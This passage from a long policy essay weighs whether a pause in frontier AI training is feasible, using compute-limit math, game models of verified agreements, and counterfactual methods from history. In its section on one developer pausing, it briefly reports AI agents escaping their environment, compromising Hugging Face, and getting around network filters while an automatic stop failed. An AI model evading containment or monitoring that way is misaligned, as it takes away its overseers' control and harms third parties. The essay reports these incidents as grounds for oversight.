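| 3× | Low end of Barnett's range | 4.2 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central figure | 2.6 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
| 16× | MIRI's median | 1.7 |
| 60× | High end of Barnett's range | 1.1 |

All these rates come from a period without a training limit, and a limit might slow progress. Much of the measured gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports the experiment, concludes that at small scales algorithms may have improved less than hardware over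 a decade. The highest rates also describe developers catching up with a capability others had already reached, sometimes by learning from the output of a stronger model, which would not exist under an effective limit.

Other factors could make the capability affordable sooner. Scher and Thiergart warn that automating AI research could speed up algorithmic progress, and they estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If algorithmic progress adds its slow rate of a factor of 3 a year, a group whose fixed budget is 1% of the money initially needed could afford the capability in 3.4 years.

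The table shows how long a limit would last if nobody revised it. Even if the limit were cut regularly, Barnett thinks control through computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. That would happen later than any date in the table.

### Acting before an unmarked deadline

With a range this wide, governments could pass the closing date without noticing. Barnett argues that they could also miss it because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a model could set off catastrophic development on its own. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

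Not knowing when a path will close is not in itself a reason to hurry. The date could be next month, thirty years away or already past, so the case for hurrying depends on how likely the path is to close while governments wait. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will come to want strict restraint, that the option would then be worth 100 units to them, and that there is an independent 10% chance that it closes within the next year. The expected loss from waiting a year is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 units. A chip register that would keep the option open with a burden of half a unit is therefore worth setting up now, but this reason alone doesn't justify a ban on frontier training with a burden of 20 units a year. If the chance of closing this year were only 1%, the expected loss would be 0.2 units, and even the register could wait.

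Environmental economists have studied the same problem. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that permanent damage favours acting before the facts are known, but that money spent on a policy can't be recovered, which favours waiting to learn more. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the second effect is often larger. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that regulation itself tends to be hard to change and path-dependent, so a government that regulates too soon may close off better options.

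Winter and Bullock reject a treaty against frontier development as bad policy, but they agree with Barnett about preparing early. Recruiting experts and arranging secure testing take years, so they think a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably start too late. Because they and Barnett disagree about restraint itself, their agreement is good evidence for the less burdensome measures, such as building expertise and reporting by developers. It doesn't extend to everything Barnett recommends. Limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, for example, would immediately burden people who may never have posed a risk.

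### An agreement that runs out of time

A path can also close while people are successfully following it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Either could secretly resume development, so each relies on having time to respond if the other does. The model is meant to find a test that any such agreement must pass, including Plan A, a proposed five-year pause.

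Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it broke the agreement after a year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74 months, although the gap in capability would be unchanged.

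With less time to respond, each country needs closer monitoring to deter the other, and monitoring costs money. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time, and 1.0 for an open race. Monitoring produces an average of m findings a month about a cheating country. If the other country has w months to respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

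m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer choose to cooperate on these terms.

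| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

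Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, so the months are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the main example the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its standard of deterrence is also low, because a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. Holding that chance to 10% would require ln 10 / 12 ≈ 0.19 findings a month even at the start, more than three times the rate either government would accept, so the agreement would never have been open under that standard.

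The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow. If the treaty also stopped both countries from adding computing power, a secret programme would run no faster in the second year than in the first.

In one variant, Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones from the scenario behind the model. At first a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a secret advance, so its threat to respond isn't credible and monitoring can't deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. Cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1 and stops being possible at month 10.4. An analyst who looked only at the first or twelfth month would call the agreement infeasible and miss the roughly four months when it was feasible.

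Political events can open a path too. The Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation, suggests in *The closing window for AI governance* that meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force leaders to act.

### The last open date

A path that was impossible by 2026 may have been possible in 2016. A historian who infers that it was already impossible in 2016 assumes that whatever blocks it now was in place then. A path that is closed at one time may also open later. Nationwide same-sex marriage had little prospect in the United States in 1988 but was law by 2015.

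A claim that a path had closed should give the last date on which it was open, say who could have taken it, and name the event that closed it. Suppose a company published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 1 March 2024, and thousands of people downloaded them. The last day the company could have kept the model out of public hands was 29 February. A government's last chance might have come earlier, if drafting and passing the necessary law would have taken a year. If somebody had already stolen a copy in January, the last open date would be earlier for both.

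A gradual change, such as the spread of chips or growing dependence on AI, rarely closes a path on a single day. A historian can accurately date the closing only to an interval, as with the on-chip meters. The historian should also give evidence that the path was open before that interval, since a path that closed in 2024 for one reason may have been blocked in 2016 for another, such as the lack of any working inspection method.

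## A worked example: is a pause in frontier AI training impossible?

In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. "We" means the United States, and Bessent ruled out a pause that also preserves the American lead. His evidence is a prediction about another government's choice, which has no bearing on whether one company could stop for two weeks or what China would do if the United States offered to stop as well.

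"A pause is impossible" could deny any of these five paths:

1. One leading developer halts its frontier training for at least a week.
2. A government halts one company's model.
3. All the leading American developers slow down together by the end of 2027.
4. The United States and China begin a joint pause, with inspections, by the end of 2030.
5. A worldwide halt begins by the end of 2030 and lasts at least ten years.

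### One developer, for days or weeks

OpenAI interrupted the training of its strongest models twice in 2026. The first followed a July incident in which its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs went ahead.

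The next halt was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot, although the run was not supposed to have live internet access. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop had failed. OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, but that OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

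In OpenAI's sentence, "with tool-use" might describe only the inference or all three activities. If it describes all three, OpenAI may have continued pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Exame mentions only reinforcement learning and internal inference as having resumed. So OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its strongest models for 11 days, and may have halted all their training.

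Either way, this refutes the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to interrupt such work for a week. OpenAI also kept its position after the August halt, since it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pauses in internal training as one way the company paces its development.

The 11-day pause doesn't refute claims that longer pauses are impossible. It doesn't show, for example, that a company could stay out of frontier training for the first half of 2027, which is about 16 times as long. OpenAI also had a reason to stop whatever its rivals did, because it was repairing its own defences. In a pause meant to hold capabilities down, a company would have to keep falling behind its rivals after the repairs were finished. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes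 this competitive problem well enough. OpenAI's rivals also had no agreed way to check that it had stopped, which hardly matters for a repair but would matter a great deal for a joint pause.

### One government, one model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

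The department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the day access returned. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for security problems and dealing with them.

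The department relied on export control law, using an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions cited in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

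The department was stretching both authorities. It had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad.

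Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, called the order a clown show but welcomed it as proof that "we can actually pause AI". The order does refute the claim that the American government could never force a leading AI company to withdraw a model. This is unlikely to have been a fluke, since the order took effect within hours and the company complied despite publicly disagreeing.

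Shapira's conclusion goes too far, though, because the order restricted access and did not forbid training. Anthropic could legally have spent those 18 days training a successor, although the ban on its foreign staff's access might have slowed the work. Its older models and other companies' models stayed available. The worldwide shutdown was more than the government had asked for, because a company able to check nationality could have kept serving Americans. The events of June therefore don't refute the claim that Washington cannot stop a training run, and they don't show that a court would have upheld the order had it lasted.

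### All the leading American developers

By September some people inside the leading companies were asking for outside restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Together with Amodei's essay, which the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported, these statements amounted to a public request for a slowdown from three of the companies that would have to carry it out.

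The prisoner's dilemma that Munster cited applies to companies slowing down voluntarily. If the U.S. government makes all American companies slow down at once, none loses ground to another, and the dilemma remains only with foreign rivals. So the government is best placed to bring about a slowdown.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, proposes four ways to do so. The simplest is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to devote all their computing power to running models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. A regulator would then only have to check how each company used its chips, not judge what a particular training run might produce. The group regards the pause as a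 stopgap until there are rules that allow some training to resume.

The case that a pause is impossible is mostly about willingness. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today. Trump and Bessent belong to the government that would have to act, so their refusal makes an attempt less likely but doesn't show that one would fail. Huang's prediction that no slowdown would happen carries less weight, because he would not be the one to order it and Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle.

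If Bessent is right about China, the United States could slow down alone for only a limited time before losing its lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead would shrink by half a month every month, so it would last a year. If American developers stopped completely, it would last six months. Both periods would be longer if Chinese developers make some of their progress by learning from American models. Bessent's premise therefore implies that a long American halt would forfeit the lead, but not that every slowdown would.

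The companies' sincerity is also in doubt. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts. But Lehane, writing for OpenAI, lists independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures the company has supported. A forecaster should give more weight to what the companies do when a bill comes up for a vote than to any essay.

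### A verified pause by the United States and China

An attempt to pause frontier AI training needs two rival governments to take part, and each must be able to tell whether the other is cheating. Advocates have proposed several ways to check this.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have physical access to frontier AI companies and could read, but not alter, staff messages, work logs, code and records of how the chips are running. They would use the companies' existing monitoring systems, so they would not have to wait for on-chip meters, which probably can't be ready by the end of 2030. They could also check compliance with rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI do AI research without human direction. However, each country would expose its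 best companies to its main rival, and the inspections would work only on labs that the inspectors know about.

Controls on chips address the problem of unknown labs. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a "hardwired pause" in the Indian newspaper Mint. Governments would halt production of AI chips that can train models and allow only chips designed to run approved models. Some of these would have the approved model built into the circuits, so nobody could practically use them to train another. The new chips would replace existing training chips over time.

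The professors conclude that a pause is feasible because so few firms can make advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most advanced circuit-printing machines. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. Anyone who tried to cheat with old chips would need to run hundreds of thousands of them for months or years to go well beyond today's frontier, while persuading the world that the chips were being used for something else. The professors acknowledge that a pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and that the companies owning the approved models could become protected monopolists.

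MIRI's draft agreement combines several of these controls. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify their use, and restrict research that could make dangerous AI easier to build. People could keep using current AI applications. The research restriction matters because a limit on computation alone becomes less effective as methods improve. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise says authorities may need the power to restrict algorithmic progress, depending on how capable AI has become.

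These designs make it hard to argue that no verification method could work. They are evidence about the chance of success if both governments try, but much weaker evidence that either will try.

#### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, gives the fullest account of how the American and Chinese governments might come to try a pause. In its "Plan A", decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the other countries were doing. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

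In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first verification hardware would cost under $10 billion, and monitoring might add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to the plan, a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

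That last argument is weaker for a full pause. Under Plan A the open projects keep advancing slowly, so a secret project has to catch up with systems that are still improving, which it would not have to do in a full pause. The undeclared 1% could also matter, because if the world had 20 million AI chips, 1% would be 200,000, close to the number that the Berkeley professors think a cheat would need. Those chips would be much less dangerous if they were spread among thousands of owners than if one government held them all.

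The authors do not expect the plan to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance, and that they see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Timewell gives the same range for adoption and reports that the authors consider an all-out race the most likely course, at 25% to 50%. The group's launch post contains none of these figures. The estimates may have changed, since Lawfare reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has already changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

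The 48% must be conditional on adoption if the estimates are consistent. An agreement can't collapse unless somebody has adopted it, so the overall chance of adoption followed by collapse can't exceed the 15% chance of adoption. That leaves a 52% chance that an adopted agreement stays in good condition for ten years. The chance of adoption followed by ten sound years is therefore between

0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 0.016 and 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 0.078

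or about 1.6% to 7.8%. Few people would stake much on odds like these, but they are far from zero, and an agreement that became "seriously impaired" might still restrain somebody.

These figures also don't separate the chance that both governments try from the chance that they succeed if they try. Friedman's critique is mainly about what would happen after they tried.

#### Friedman's objection

Friedman argues that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that each side would have reason to keep. The American and Chinese governments may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. To attract China, Plan A would give it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, while Beijing would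 see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections wouldn't resolve these objections, because they can only show whether a country has broken the agreement.

A small example shows how much depends on the two governments' beliefs. Suppose the winner of a race would gain 100 units, and there is a probability q that the race ends in a disaster in which both get nothing. The United States thinks it would win 70% of the races that avoid disaster, and China thinks it would win 50% of them. Racing then seems worth 70(1 − q) to the United States and 50(1 − q) to China. An agreement that avoids the disaster has 100 units to divide, so it can satisfy both only if

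70(1 − q) + 50(1 − q) ≤ 100, so q ≥ 1/6 ≈ 0.17

If both governments put the risk of disaster at 5%, no division of the gains satisfies them both, however good the inspections are. This supports Friedman. At 30%, many divisions would work. This supports Plan A, which predicts that governments will change their positions once they understand the stakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade at more than 10%. If both governments in this example put the risk at exactly 10%, they would still find no deal.

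Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under an international regime. He describes Chinese policy as supporting international AI safety while insisting on sovereignty, the right to develop and technological self-reliance. That is a reason to expect hard bargaining over inspections, but it isn't a refusal. Commentary on a Fudan University page points out the strict limits of Anthropic's earlier proposal for a coordinated pause, but a university's commentary is little guide to the government's position. Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" may well be right if China is asked to stop alone. Nobody has tested whether China would stop in exchange for an American halt, because the Trump administration has refused to pause.

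Friedman's other objections are about whether the two governments could carry out an agreement. In the United States private companies own the data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts can block orders, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Friedman says Plan A assumes each government has the other's strengths. It also allows about three years to account for nearly all of the world's AI chips, although many of the necessary systems don't exist, according to the project's own assessment.

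Third countries further complicate a pause. The concentrated supply chain that makes the hardwired pause enforceable also gives the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and a few others bargaining power. Plan A would also place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where a rival could destroy them if the agreement failed. Friedman warns that such exposed sites might tempt someone to strike first during a false alarm.

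Friedman's objections are persuasive against a sudden grand bargain but less so against a slower route, and he says explicitly that cooperation with China is not impossible. He would start with crisis hotlines, advance notices, shared tests for particular dangers and limited inspections, and he treats Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. So he and Plan A's proponents disagree largely about timing and sequence, and both think the plan is unlikely to be adopted soon.

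### Ten years or more

The Berkeley professors say that a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Their estimate depends mostly on that rate. Suppose someone violating the pause needs 300,000 chips today to train a model well beyond the frontier. The table shows how many chips would be enough later if the computation required fell at a steady rate.

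| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | about 40,000 | about 5,200 |
| 2× | about 9,400 | about 290 |
| 3× | about 1,200 | about 5 |

At a threefold fall, the low end of the range Barnett cites, inspectors would eventually have to find a machine that fits in a cupboard. A pause would probably slow this progress by depriving researchers of chips for large experiments, and restrictions on research could slow it further. But a ten-year halt that controls only chips depends on the rate falling well below its recent level.

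Governments would also have to remain willing. The professors answer that states are playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheats now loses the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 units a year to each country, secret cheating is worth 5 a year until the other side discovers it, and the race that follows is worth 1 a year. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. If discovery takes k years, cooperation pays when

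δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

δ must be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one year, 0.71 if it takes two, and 0.87 if it takes five. Slower detection therefore requires more patient governments, and the professors list impatience in Washington and Beijing among their caveats.

The argument fails altogether if a state can cheat and gain a lead that its rivals can't punish. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies that such a lead is possible. The threat of a future race would then deter nobody, and a pause would hold only if inspectors caught a secret project before it succeeded. The professors' comparison with nuclear weapons would also be less reassuring, because a state that secretly built its first bomb still faced rivals with bombs of their own.

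If the risk of collapse or serious impairment is the same every year, the 48% estimate for Plan A works out to about 6% a year, which gives an adopted agreement a 72% chance of lasting five years in good condition. A complete halt would probably be harder to sustain than Plan A, since it would deny both countries the gains from even slow progress.

### The verdicts

The verdicts below are as of December 2026.

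| Path | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| One leading developer halts frontier training for at least a week | Possible, because OpenAI halted at least the reinforcement learning of its strongest models for 11 days. A six-month halt by one company is untested. | For the six-month version, accounts showing that the company would run out of cash before the end |
| A government halts one company's model | Possible for access to a released model, because the United States did it for 18 days. Stopping a training run by order is probably feasible but untested. | A court ruling that the government has no power over training, with no new law to supply it |
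| All the leading American developers slow down together by the end of 2027 | Feasible for the federal government, but unlikely while the president opposes it | A presidential reversal, or a bill with enough votes to override a veto |
| The United States and China begin a verified joint pause by the end of 2030 | Unlikely, but nobody has identified a step with no real chance of success | Upwards, an agreement to let each other's inspectors into even one frontier company. Downwards, proof that either side has a large undeclared stock of chips |
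| A worldwide halt begins by the end of 2030 and lasts at least ten years | Very unlikely, with a chance of a few per cent at most, but not impossible | Upwards, evidence that training efficiency barely improves without large experiments. Downwards, a dangerous model trained on a handful of ordinary chips |

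## Judging a path that was not taken

Events will eventually settle most forecasts about a pause by 2030, but they can't settle claims about what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. Calling the race between AI companies unavoidable is a claim of this kind, because it means the race would have happened even if the people involved had chosen differently. The antecedent of such a claim is the changed fact it starts with, and the consequent is the result that supposedly follows.

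### Weber's objective possibility

The sociologist Max Weber worked out a test for these claims in an early 1900s essay, now part of *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. He distinguished two meanings of "possible". A bystander who answers "It's possible" when asked whether a train has already passed the station means "I don't know". The historian Eduard Meyer, however, was claiming knowledge when he wrote that Greece might have developed a priestly, religious culture if the Persians had won the battle of Marathon in 490 BC. Greece already had oracles and mystery cults, the Persians liked to govern subject peoples through their national religions, and such conditions tend to produce such a culture. Weber called this a judgement of objective possibility.

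To judge a path that was not taken, a historian imagines the situation with one condition removed or changed. She divides the rest of the situation into parts simple enough to compare with general knowledge of how people behave, then works out whether the result would have differed in any way that matters to her inquiry. If it wouldn't have, the condition was not a significant cause. Meyer thought this was largely true of two shots fired in Berlin in March 1848, because almost any accident would have set off the revolution that followed. He thought Bismarck's decision to go to war in 1866 was a significant cause.

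Weber called a group of conditions an adequate cause of a result if they would produce it in combination with most of the other circumstances that might have accompanied them. A loaded die, for example, favours one face however the player shakes the box. If the result needed some unusual addition, he called this chance causation. He thought historians could judge how strongly the conditions favoured a result but could not put a number on it, because they can't repeat a revolution like a throw of a die. He also rejected the word "must", since a Persian victory would have favoured a different Greek culture without guaranteeing one.

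In Weber's terms, people who call the AI race inevitable are claiming that cheap chips, published methods and eager investors were an adequate cause, so that almost any triggering event would have started it. Their opponents think it depended on the choices of particular people.

### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, partly because writers can easily pick the ones that suit their theories. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria to limit that freedom. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) explains and revises them.

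To be clear, a historian needs to state the antecedent, the consequent and the steps between them. "Without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, there would have been no war" is too vague. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to a shot that hit no one than to one that missed the archduke and killed his wife. "No war" could mean no world war or no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and it could cover that summer or several years. "If OpenAI had been more careful" is also too vague. But every added detail makes the antecedent less probable, so Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail.

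Cotenability requires the antecedent to be consistent with everything else the historian assumes. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because people would have invented the motor car sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could have built railways too. A historian who imagines a world without OpenAI can make the same mistake. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, recounts that DeepMind paid little attention to large language models until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and helped start its first one in 2020. Without OpenAI, DeepMind might still have built such a model, but a historian can't assume it would have done so in 2020 on Irving's advice.

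Under the minimal-rewrite rule, a historian changes as little of the real past as possible. A few hundred more votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2001. But whatever might have made the Soviet Union a democracy by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy itself. The rule limits only the imagined change, not its consequences. The political scientist Frank Harvey argues that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq as George W. Bush did, in which case the small change would have left the outcome much the same.

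Fit with theory means that well-established theories should support the steps from antecedent to consequent. Nobody can observe those steps, so judging them depends more on theory than ordinary history does. Levy admits that international relations has few established laws, and he accepts narrower generalisations as long as they don't contradict one another.

Testing whether a counterfactual fits statistical regularities requires evidence from many cases. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders. Luck largely determines whether an attempt succeeds, so the comparison resembles an experiment. They found that successful assassinations affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, which gives general support to counterfactuals about individual leaders. There is no such sample of AI companies that nearly lost their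 founders. Where statistics are missing, Levy would accept other evidence, such as documents showing what people planned to do.

The last criterion, testable implications, guards against theories invented for a single case. Any generalisation behind the counterfactual should also predict real cases. Suppose a historian claims that if OpenAI had not released a popular chatbot, a rival would have done so within a year, because companies with similar technology launch at similar times. This generalisation can be tested on image generators, which OpenAI, Midjourney and Stability AI all released within about half a year in 2022. Their timing supports it, but only weakly, because the later companies could see how the public had received the first product.

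### Which alternatives may count

In *Virtual History*, the historian Niall Ferguson adds the rule that historians should consider only alternatives that surviving records show people considered at the time. The rule keeps historians from crediting people in the past with ideas that nobody had then. Levy describes a narrower version, by Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, that admits only options that were available and that the people in charge narrowly rejected. Paul Schroeder prefers a wider version that includes options people could have taken but failed to see.

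Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, calls Ferguson's rule a straitjacket. The rule limits history to elites who kept records and felt safe writing down their thoughts, and it excludes accidents altogether. Franz Ferdinand died after his procession took a wrong turning and his car stopped in front of one of the assassins. Keeping to the planned route would be a tiny and likely change to history, so it easily satisfies the minimal-rewrite rule, but it fails Ferguson's rule because nobody had considered the wrong turning beforehand.

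Ferguson has trouble keeping to the rule himself. He argues in *The Pity of War* that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War. Lebow points out that the German chancellor never seriously considered the larger army this would have required, and that Ferguson describes the necessary spending as politically impossible.

Levy offers a better test for neglected options, which is to ask why people neglected them. If a message went astray in an organisation that normally worked well, people could easily have chosen the option. If leaders ignored it because they thought it unaffordable or politically ruinous, a historian who restores the option must also change the leaders' beliefs, which is no longer a small change to history.

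The difference matters for AI because companies make many decisions in private conversations. Ngo reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a long document in about 2018 arguing that much more computation would produce much more capable AI, and never released it. If the only record of an alternative were in a document like that, Ferguson's rule would exclude the alternative until somebody published the document, even though later publication can't change which paths were open in 2018.

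Lebow also thinks the demands for theory and statistics are too strict for history. Political scientists disagree about which theories are good. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found that researchers had let ideology influence which cases they counted as successes for military deterrence, so even the statistics were suspect. The demand for theory can also conflict with the minimal-rewrite rule. Theories of world politics mostly concern large structures, such as the number of great powers, and changing one of these structures means rewriting much of history. The most believable small changes, such as an illness or a lost message, come from outside any political theory.

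Lebow therefore distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. A plausible-world counterfactual starts from a change that could realistically have happened and has a real chance of leading to the supposed outcome. A miracle counterfactual starts from something that could not have happened, or that would need a huge rewrite of history. John Mueller's study of the Cold War imagines a world without nuclear weapons, which is a miracle counterfactual because preventing their invention would take a century of different science and politics. Lebow adds that plausible changes might still have altered when the weapons arrived. Miracle counterfactuals help expose the assumptions in a theory, but they can't show that a path was open to anyone.

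For plausible worlds Lebow proposes eight criteria. He keeps clarity, cotenability and small changes, and he reduces the demand for theory to a request that historians declare the theories and findings they rely on. The other four deal with what surrounds and follows the antecedent:

- **Enabling conditions.** Whatever makes the antecedent possible must be realistic too. Quarantines might have saved many lives during the Black Death, but fourteenth-century towns would first have had to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and then to impose the quarantines on their merchants.
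- **Compound probability.** Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65, Romanticism and nationalism weaken as a result, and the Holocaust never happens. Five steps with a 50% chance each give only about 3%, and eight give 0.4%.
- **Interconnection.** A more hawkish President Nixon might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he would probably also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and then there might have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.
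- **Second-order counterfactuals.** Later events can return history to its old course. If the Spanish Armada had conquered England in 1588, the English might soon have thrown off Spain's weaker next king.

Lebow warns that the low probability of one specific alternative in the Mozart example doesn't make the real outcome inevitable, because there were many other alternatives, each improbable on its own. Historians should therefore say whether they are defending one particular world, a group of similar worlds, or any world other than the real one.

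How strictly to judge an alternative path depends on the claim. A single plausible way of avoiding the AI race is enough to refute the claim that nobody could have avoided it, so rules that exclude accidents and unrecorded options make that claim look stronger than it is. Those stricter rules are reasonable when someone claims that one decision would have prevented the race, because they have to show that every later step was likely.

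### Did anyone have the power to avoid the AI race?

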